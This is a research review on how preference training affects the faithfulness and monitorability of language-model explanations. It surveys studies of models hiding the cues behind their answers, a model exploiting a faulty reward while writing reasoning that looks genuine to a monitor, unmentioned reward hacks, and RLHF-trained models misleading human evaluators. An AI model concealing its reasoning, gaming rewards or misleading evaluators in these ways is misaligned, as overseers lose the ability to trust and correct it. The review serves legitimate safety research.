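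They tried two rules for adding the confession. The any-change rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The cued-answer rule adds it only if the model gave the answer the cue pointed to when the cue was present but not when it was absent. The second rule avoids adding confessions for accidental changes, but it requires knowing in advance which answer the cue favours.

When the Gemma-based reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the 8B model, the cued-answer rule removed 41% of the cue's effect on the maths task and 71% on the pronoun task. The any-change rule removed 9% on the maths task and 32% on the pronoun task. Adding the confession to every response did very little, so the improvement came from the information about which answers had changed, not from the extra sentence.

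The results after DPO were more mixed. The table gives the percentage of the 8B model's responses that were unfaithful. Ferreira and colleagues counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer without acknowledging the cue and gave a different answer when the cue was absent.

| Task, reward model and type of answer | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO, any-change rule | DPO, cued-answer rule |
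|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama-based, single | 24.8 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Maths, Llama-based, majority | 27.2 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| Maths, Gemma-based, single | 24.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| Maths, Gemma-based, majority | 27.2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| Pronouns, Llama-based, single | 13.7 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Pronouns, Llama-based, majority | 14.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Pronouns, Gemma-based, single | 13.7 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
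| Pronouns, Gemma-based, majority | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

Ordinary DPO made unfaithful responses more common in six of the eight rows, though in one the increase was less than a percentage point. In the pronoun task, the outcome depended on the reward model. With majority answers, training on the Gemma-based model's choices raised the unfaithful share from 14.1% to 25.0%, while training on the Llama-based model's choices lowered it to 9.8%. Both runs used the same language model, prompts and algorithm, so DPO alone does not explain the increase.

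The repair did better than ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the pronoun task, it always reduced the share of unfaithful explanations to below its starting level. In maths, the gains were small, and with majority answers the repaired models were still less faithful than the model before training.

The repair mostly discourages the model from using the cue, and does less to make it admit using it. It adds an admission to every response whose answer changed, including those that already contained one. The model therefore gains little from either hiding or mentioning the cue, and the surest way to a better score is to work without it. When the Gemma-based reward model picked the best of 16 responses under the cued-answer rule, accuracy on the maths task fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, but acknowledgement stayed at about 2%. After DPO, acknowledgement did rise in some pronoun comparisons. Discouraging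 use of the cue is what a bank would want if its model were using postcodes against the rules. The repair would be less useful for late payments, which the model may consider and should disclose, because a reward model has no reason to give a response a lower score for relying on them.

There is little evidence yet on whether the benefit transfers. Ferreira and colleagues gave the maths-trained models 300 questions about software principles in the same format. The cue had a smaller effect than after ordinary DPO in two of four comparisons with the any-change rule and three of four with the cued-answer rule, but the reduction was always less than three points.

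### What a judge prefers when the answers are the same

In both of Ferreira and colleagues' tasks, an instruction conflicted with a useful cue. When they removed the instruction from the maths prompts, the Gemma-based reward model gave correct responses high scores whether or not they acknowledged the book. Honest explanations lost points only when they revealed that the model had done something forbidden. If this were true in general, preference training would threaten faithfulness only where a model has a rule to break.

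Chua and Evans's results suggest that the problem is wider. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, did so only 7% of the time. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Chat models like V3 are usually trained with reward models that score the entire response. Chua and Evans suspected that such reward models favour explanations that leave out the cue.

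To test this, they had three reasoning models answer the same questions repeatedly and collected pairs of responses in which the cue had led to the same answer but only one response acknowledged the cue. A reward based on the final answer would score both responses the same. They did not have the companies' reward models, so they had GPT-4o rate each response separately from 0 to 10, telling it to rate responses higher if they followed the user's instructions.

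GPT-4o usually preferred the unfaithful response. Excluding ties, Chua and Evans report that it did so 63% to 71% of the time overall, depending on which model wrote the responses. Their rates for individual types of cue range from 65% to 100%. The overall rates are too low to be averages of these, and some of the individual estimates have margins of error of nearly 40 points, so the finding that GPT-4o preferred unfaithful responses is more trustworthy than the estimates of how often it did.

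Some of the prompts told the model not to be swayed by the cue, which would explain a low rating for admitting its influence. But the professor prompts had no such warning, and the unfaithful response still got the higher rating 74% to 84% of the time. The same was true when the cue was a black square that marked the right answers to some example questions and then a wrong option in the real one. Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model may penalize a true acknowledgement as if it were made up, because it has no information that the answer changed. Users may also prefer a tidy explanation to one that goes back and forth between the evidence and a professor's opinion.

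They also found a separate effect of length. When they ignored the ratings and always chose the shorter response, they picked the unfaithful one 69% of the time for Gemini's responses, 73% for DeepSeek's and 82% for those of QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen series. Leaving something out makes a response shorter, so a developer who penalises long answers would favour unfaithful explanations even if no judge marked down honesty. How much this matters depends on how the training affects length. In Lambert's comparison of Tülu 3 checkpoints, the preference stage made the answer longer, whereas the developers of OLMo 3, another open model, took steps to shorten answers at that stage.

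GPT-4o's preference as a judge shows only an incentive, because Chua and Evans did not train a model on its ratings. GPT-4o following a one-line instruction also may not behave like a reward model fitted to human choices. The difference between R1 and V3 might reflect the example answers V3 learned from as much as any reward model. DeepSeek trained a Llama 70B model to imitate R1's reasoning, and that model acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the original Llama. Imitating R1 was therefore enough to reproduce much of its tendency to do so.

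### The same model before and after

The clearest evidence would come from running a cue test on one model after SFT and again after preference training. Ferreira and colleagues' experiments do not do this, because Meta had already preference-trained both Llama models. Their DPO run added another round, using the same kind of prompts they later tested on. Acknowledgement on the maths task was below 3% before that run, so it could hardly fall further. It may already have been that low after SFT, or Meta's preference training may have lowered it.

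Few studies make this comparison. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically compared the effects of even DPO and GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, on the faithfulness of reasoning. Three studies from 2026 follow open models from SFT through DPO, but they measure other properties relevant to the question.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models report documents accurately. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and dispute in the other, and asked for summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. After SFT, Tülu 3 70B was faithful 4.2 percentage points less often when it disagreed with the document.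 After DPO, the gap was 31.2 points. The gap grew from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the 8B version, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo 3 7B.

The way the summaries failed also changed. On safety-related topics, the share of Tülu 3 70B's summaries that stated the opposite of the document with no warning to the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own models from a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap again roughly doubled, from 9.7 points after SFT to 21.8 after DPO. They warn that this does not show whether the algorithm or the preference data was responsible. The data did matter, because the gap halved when they rebuilt the comparisons so that faithful summaries won and repeated only the DPO stage. But a summary reports on a document, not on the model's own reasons, so a model that hides its disagreement with a text might still explain a loan decision accurately.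 *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to raise scores for the faithfulness of reasoning itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied self-explanations directly and found a change in the opposite direction. They argue that cue tests are becoming less useful because the cues seldom change the newest models' answers. They instead measured how much an explanation improves simulatability, which is how accurately other models can predict the model's answers to slightly different cases, such as a patient of another age. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%.

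In OLMo 3, this score rose overall during post-training in both the 7B and 32B models, with and without long reasoning, although the extra round of SFT for the versions without long reasoning lowered it. Mayne and colleagues say only that post-training "may improve" faithfulness, and they tested a single family of models. Their result still counts against any general claim that explanations get worse after SFT.

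Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether OLMo 3 7B uses its written working when it adds numbers. Dalton blocked the model from drawing on particular statements in its working and measured how much its predictions for later words changed. Blocking a statement that used a carry changed these predictions more after DPO than after SFT. But writing out the working produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy only at the last checkpoint, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO checkpoint therefore seems to have relied more on its working without getting better answers from it. Dalton treats statements that influence the answer as more likely to be faithful, but does not test faithfulness directly, and a model can depend on a written mistake as well as on a correct step.

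Zahraei and colleagues' results can be reconciled with Mayne and colleagues' by considering whether a judge would penalise an honest explanation. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions involve predicting things like heart disease, diabetes or income, where an honest explanation contains little that a judge would mark down, whereas many of Zahraei and colleagues' documents contain claims that a judge would not want a model to repeat. Similarly, in Ferreira and colleagues' maths task, a model lost points for acknowledging the book only if the prompt had forbidden its use.

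Mayne and colleagues also checked whether models were hiding sensitive factors. They counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictor models got the new case wrong after reading it. In the income questions, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the new case differed in race, sex or age, but were more likely to be when it differed in education or occupation. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant factors, and were not covering up bias. Moral dilemmas may be an exception, since explanations there closed only 6.0% of the gap on average, compared with 42.8% in the diabetes questions.

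## Whether explanations can be trained to be faithful

In most of these experiments, the judges rewarded something other than faithfulness, such as a correct answer or a tidy explanation. A supporter of preference training can therefore blame the reward rather than the method. A developer who can measure faithfulness can use that measurement to choose the preferred and rejected responses for DPO.

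### Picking winners with a faithfulness test

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tried to train three small chat models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to give more faithful explanations. For each multiple-choice question about science or logic, a model wrote 40 different chains of thought. The team scored them with one faithfulness test and used the highest- and lowest-scoring as the preferred and rejected responses for DPO. They repeated this with five tests, each of which changes something and checks what happens to the answer.

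| Test | What the researchers do | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off before it reaches the answer | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Added mistake | Replace a word with its opposite and let the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler text | Replace the reasoning with dots | The original answer becomes less likely |
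| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Removed knowledge | Adjust the weights so that the model unlearns what one step states | The answer changes |

If a model gives its answer a probability of 80% after its full reasoning and 50% when a row of dots replaces that reasoning, its score on the filler test is 0.3. The score on the removed-knowledge test is the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer. If removing two of five steps individually changes it, the score is 0.4. The removed-knowledge test takes about 20 minutes per question on a powerful graphics chip, while the filler test takes less than 0.05 seconds.

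DPO raised the target score in 29 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and test. The team also trained copies of the models to imitate only the preferred reasoning, which is close to the control needed to isolate the effect of comparisons. Imitation raised the target score in 26 of 30 combinations. The average gain across all tests was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with imitation. Including the rejected reasoning in training therefore seems to help, although both gains are small on scales that go up to 1.

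If the tests all measured the same quality, training a model on one should raise its scores on the others. Among the four tests that alter the text, training on one raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases. Training on the test that adds mistakes lowered the score on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model that becomes more sensitive to changed words also reacts to harmless rewording.

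The team recommends removed knowledge as the best training target because they found that its benefits carried over more consistently. Their counts barely support this. Training on the text-altering tests raised the removed-knowledge score in 40 of 48 cases, or 83%. Training on removed knowledge raised the text-altering scores in 47 of 55 cases, or 85%, but that count excludes one Llama run on the logic questions that went badly. Including it gives 48 of 60, or 80%.

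To learn what the higher scores reflected, the team read the 27 Qwen responses that had improved most after DPO. Fifteen had improved sharply on more than one test, usually because the reasoning now fitted the chosen answer better. For example, when asked which wheel would stop a car quicker, the model argued for dry brake pads before training but chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but claimed that they increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Four of the 15 responses gave wrong answers like this one. A faithful explanation can contain a false belief, but the score doesn't show whether the model chose wet pads because of its belief about water or made up the belief to support its choice.

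The other 12 responses improved on only one test. In two of them, the model originally began with the decisive fact, but after training it went through the options first. The researchers interpret this as less after-the-fact rationalisation. It may be, but the early-answering score can also rise because the decisive sentence comes later, in the part they cut off. Eight responses improved only on the added-mistake test. They remained correct and mainly became shorter, falling from an average of 899 characters to 730. Shorter reasoning may give the model less chance to recover from a corrupted word, and it need not disclose anything new.

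The team left out cue tests because the results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement of the cue. The experiments therefore don't show whether training a model this way would make its explanations more likely to mention that a professor's opinion had influenced its answer. The team describes all its tests as proxies and doesn't claim to have validated them.

Some evidence suggests that a proxy of this kind can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. One measure, similar to the filler test, was how far a model's answers shifted when it could not see its own reasoning. By that measure, the DeepSeek model looked more faithful.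 Measures based on how predictable the answer was from the reasoning, and on how sensitive it was to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning, correctly ranked Qwen3 8B as more faithful. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a model can depend more on its reasoning than another does and still disclose its reasons less often.

### Asking another model to rate the reasoning

Having another model read and rate the reasoning takes far fewer resources. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, from December 2025, used such ratings to compare two training methods on grade-school maths problems. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several responses to one question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For example, if one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is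 0.25, so training favours the response that earned 1.

The team trained Qwen2.5 chat models of four sizes. GRPO rewarded correct answers, valid numbers and the right format, while DPO used about 1,200 existing preference pairs. Neither method trained on a faithfulness measure. At the largest size, 14B, a judge model rated the reasoning 0.748 out of 1 after GRPO and 0.576 after DPO. On a test of whether the reasoning implied a reference explanation, GRPO scored 0.491 and DPO scored 0.314. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for DPO. The team concluded that GRPO tends to produce reasoning that reflects the model's internal decisions more faithfully.

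The scores can't establish whether the explanations are faithful. The judge rated coherence and correctness, and the other test compared the reasoning with an explanation unrelated to the model. A network that had memorised the answers to its sums and learned to describe carrying could score very well on both. The judge's rating also largely followed accuracy: between the smallest and largest GRPO models, the rating rose from 0.120 to 0.748 as accuracy rose from 25.0% to 75.5%.

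The study is limited even as a comparison of explanation quality. It gives no scores for the models before training, so readers can't tell whether GRPO improved the explanations or DPO made them worse. The two methods also used different data, and DPO made three passes through its data while GRPO made one.

### Editing the steps before the answer

Another way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to edit the reasoning in a case where we know what decision should result. A bank might have a model fill in a checklist about each applicant and then apply a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone who fails two items. If a clerk corrects an item, the model should apply the rule to the corrected checklist.

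*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four tasks of this kind. In one, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a true-or-false checklist and works out the grade. The researchers checked whether the grade matched the model's own checklist. They then edited the checklist, asked for the grade again, and checked whether it matched the edited version. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that passed both checks was on average 18 to 23 percentage points below the share that passed the first.

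Some of this gap came from difficulty with the calculation, since most of it disappeared when the models could pass their list to a program that computed the result. But on a task of tracing a short computer program step by step, strong models seemed to work out the result from the program itself rather than from their trace. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time but passed both checks only 16% of the time.

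Somov and colleagues then trained two models with DPO. The preferred response followed the edited steps, and the rejected one kept the original answer. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed both checks.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 52 | 73 | 27 | 29 |
| Checking facts | 31 | 29 | 26 | 29 |
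| Checking claims against tables | 19 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Tracing code | 30 | 37 | 22 | 34 |

The improvement was large in two or three cases and slight or absent in the rest. On fact-checking, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its verdicts matched its own checklist 93% of the time, up from 72%. But the model was no more likely to pass both checks than before, so these gains are not good evidence that the checklist had become a much better guide to how it reached its verdict.

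Where the training worked, it taught the models to follow an edited checklist, which is useful to a clerk who wants to correct a decision. This is weaker evidence that the models' explanations are faithful, because a model could learn to follow edits and still fill in its own checklist to suit a verdict it had already reached.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposed a reward that needs no edits, labels or judge. It favours reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The underlying quantity is mutual information, which here measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt.

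To estimate it, the model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt x. For a response with reasoning z and output o, the estimate is

log π(o|z, x) − log [ average of π(o|z_k, x) over all the chains of thought z_k ]

The first term is high if the output is likely after this particular reasoning, and the second is high if the output is likely no matter which reasoning comes before it.

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought about a loan application. Two conclude that the debts are too high, and the model then refuses the loan with 90% probability. The other two conclude that the income is sufficient, and the model then refuses with 10% probability. The average probability of refusal is 50%. A response that finds the debts too high and refuses scores log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. One that finds the debts too high but approves the loan scores log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61. Now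 suppose that all four chains of thought contain only general remarks about responsible lending, and the model refuses with 90% probability after each. A refusal then scores log(0.9/0.9), or 0, because the remarks make no difference to the decision.

Anwar and colleagues used 16 chains of thought per prompt, divided the mutual-information estimate by the length of the output, capped it, and added it to the ordinary task reward. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen 7B model on hard maths problems with a faulty reward that accepted any negative number as correct. A second model monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating, and its verdict was part of the reward. The model learned to exploit the fault while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding the mutual-information term reduced the cheating and made the reasoning more transparent. The new reward kept reasoning about as easy to monitor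 as did a method that directly rewarded the model when the monitor reached the right conclusion, which requires knowing that conclusion in advance.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest using the reward in a separate stage of post-training. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the added stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses and increased the reasoning's effect on the final answer.

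These results are promising for catching misbehaviour, but monitorability isn't the same as faithfulness. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries some information about the output. They also prove that this condition isn't sufficient, because the information may concern something other than what the monitor is looking for. They note that a justification written after the fact, or reasoning that repeats parts of the output, can meet the condition too. Their theory deals with properties of the output, such as whether a program only works on the tests the model has seen. A refusal letter looks the same whether or not the applicant's postcode mattered, so the model could score well on monitorability without ever mentioning postcodes.

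Jia and colleagues call reasoning faithful if, once it is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer. By this definition, if a model writes the same thing about two applicants' debts but refuses 90% of the time for one postcode and 50% for another, its reasoning is incomplete. The researchers kept the reward the same but changed how the model learns from it, for instance by preventing updates from strengthening the direct connection between prompt and answer. They tried this on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, on code repair and on general maths. The models revealed more of their shortcuts in their reasoning, and in some settings wrong hints misled them less often.

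### Visible reasoning in 2026

Jia et al. and Anwar et al. both used reinforcement learning that rewards checkable results. Most of the training that teaches current models to reason at length also uses this method, so changes in how much those models' reasoning reveals are mostly not due to training on human preferences.

Rewarding checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even when nobody trains for that. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports such gains, although they were negligible when the training tasks were too hard. Higher monitorability often coincided with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, so a monitor may learn more from the reasoning while the model relies on it less.

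OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It studied two indicators, which OpenAI calls imperfect. They are how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and controllability, a model's ability to control its chain of thought in ways that make it less monitorable. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

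This weakens one of the better arguments for trusting written reasoning, which is that a model has to write out whatever it can't work out internally. As base models improve, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and wants all leading developers to publish how their models perform without written reasoning.

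Others have reported similar signs. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

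Preference training could add to the problem if the judges see the reasoning and score it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run whose reward put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks (exploiting a flaw in the reward) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. Showing the judges only the final answer may not be enough to prevent the problem, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding outputs alone can still make the reasoning less informative.

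## Whether people can better predict and judge the trained model

An explanation that leaves out part of what produced an answer may still help people use a model. A loan applicant wants to know what would happen if they asked for a smaller loan, and a bank clerk wants to know which decisions to check. For them, preference training would make the model more transparent if it helped them predict more accurately what the model will do and when it will be wrong.

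### Pleasing explanations and predictive ones

Suppose a model is asked whether eagles can fly, and it answers yes, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this example to introduce two measures of simulatability. Precision is the share of a reader's predictions that are correct, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. If a reader can infer answers to eight follow-up questions and the model gives the expected answer to six, precision is 75%. Generality is how varied those questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs. "All birds can fly" implies answers about penguins,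 ostriches and sparrows, while a remark about eagles' wings implies little about anything except eagles. In practice, the two measures were almost uncorrelated.

One of GPT-4's real explanations failed in the same way. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mainly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, so a judge comparing it with another would have had little reason to mark it down.

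Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions like this one. Language models wrote the follow-up questions, and three people judged what each explanation implied about each follow-up question. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Whether the model reasoned before answering or explained its answer afterwards made no clear difference.

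People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was practically zero (0.012). Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not explain the result. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval, as in RLHF, may not make explanations more predictive. The argument that explanations can please people without helping them predict a model comes largely from this finding.

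The finding supports only a modest version of that argument. A correlation of zero implies that selecting plausible explanations would neither raise nor lower precision. Chen and colleagues also did not train a model or measure how well people would have predicted the answers without any explanation.

### How much an explanation adds

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from considering the same question twice.

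Their notes suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that clearly applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, the explanation gave volunteers no basis for a prediction. Sometimes an explanation misled them. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

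Explanations improved language models' predictions far more than people's. They raised the accuracy of a weaker judge model by about 31 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one by about 15. The judges could decline to predict if they had too little information, so part of the gain may have come from declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers made their own guesses, as ordinary users do.

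The largest study of the subject, by Mayne and colleagues, used only models as predictors. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models they tested. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. The average gain was 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and about 5 for the two stronger ones, which could already predict most answers. Explanations helped partly by making predictors less likely to expect changes that did not happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected it to change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it.

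### Which explanations help

A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared several kinds of explanation. Three small chat models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves. For others, the researchers altered parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most affected the answer, then reported it in a fixed template or had GPT-4o mini write it up more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

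| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The result for the fluent rewriting is the most relevant to preference training. The rewriting used evidence from the same analysis as the templates but added only about 2 points, while the stiff template that quoted a whole sentence added 10 to 17. Hong and Roth did not ask people which version they preferred. If judges prefer the smoother one, as seems likely, preference training would produce explanations that are more pleasant to read but less useful for prediction.

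Chain of thought did much better here than explanations written after the answer, whereas both earlier studies had found little difference between the two. Mayne and colleagues even found that Qwen 3 models' final explanations, which averaged 135 words, helped predictors more than their chains of thought, which averaged 722. The task may account for some of chain of thought's advantage here, because reasoning about a passage can mention facts that answer other questions about it. In both cases that Hong and Roth print, the chain of thought discusses exactly what the follow-up question asks. But the task can't account for all of the advantage, because chains of thought were also the only explanations that consistently helped when the researchers trained a small model to imitate the larger ones.

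An explanation can improve prediction without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping explanations between models that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap to perfect prediction, and explanations from other developers' models closed 31.7%. Most of the benefit in both studies seems to have come from information about the question rather than about the model.

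### Whether people notice wrong answers

People also need to know when to reject an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this harder. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both models had already gone through SFT, so the comparison isolates the reinforcement learning stage better than most.

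For the story questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. The programming reward came from tests instead of a preference model. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The table gives percentages before and after reinforcement learning.

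| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Story, general reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though barely more of them were correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and evaluators mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often.

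The trained story model defended wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. Training the programming model on a stand-in for human approval made even its output less readable. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests of their own. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

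In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to about 480, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When the critics ran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

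The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, the full stories and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, entirely to the missing text, but their own experiment doesn't quite support this. When they truncated the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell, so the change of model or prompt must have mattered too.

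Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained only one of the three setups. They found that the code had truncated roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task. They report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information part of the design, because real judges often lack the time to check a long text.

The evaluators' mistakes are still informative, because wrong answers fooled them even though they had the whole story. But the study is weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces models that mislead people. Its results and the critics' both fit the view that judges reward correct answers when they can check them and persuasive answers when they can't. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. An applicant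 who rates a refusal letter without seeing how the bank handled other applications is more like a judge who never saw the story.

### Confidence

Users who can't check an answer may rely on how sure the model seems. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterward.

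One reason may be that RLHF can turn a mild preference into near certainty. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B and β is 0.5, training raises the probability of A to about 95%, but it adds no new evidence, so A is still right only 70% of the time.

Most users never see these probabilities and depend on what the model writes. Mayne and colleagues asked models to state whether their confidence was high, medium or low. Across all the models, answers were correct 57.3% of the time when confidence was high, 58.1% when it was medium and 67.8% when it was low, though models seldom chose "low". Stated confidence was therefore no guide to whether an answer was right. (Many of the questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, are hard for anyone to answer from a few facts.)

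However, explanations helped predictors more when the model expressed high confidence, raising their accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 when it expressed low confidence. This pattern was consistent in the commercial models but not in the small open ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. A confident answer from a commercial model may be more useful for predicting the model's next answer than for judging what is true. The study tested only finished models on this point, so it can't show whether preference training caused the pattern.

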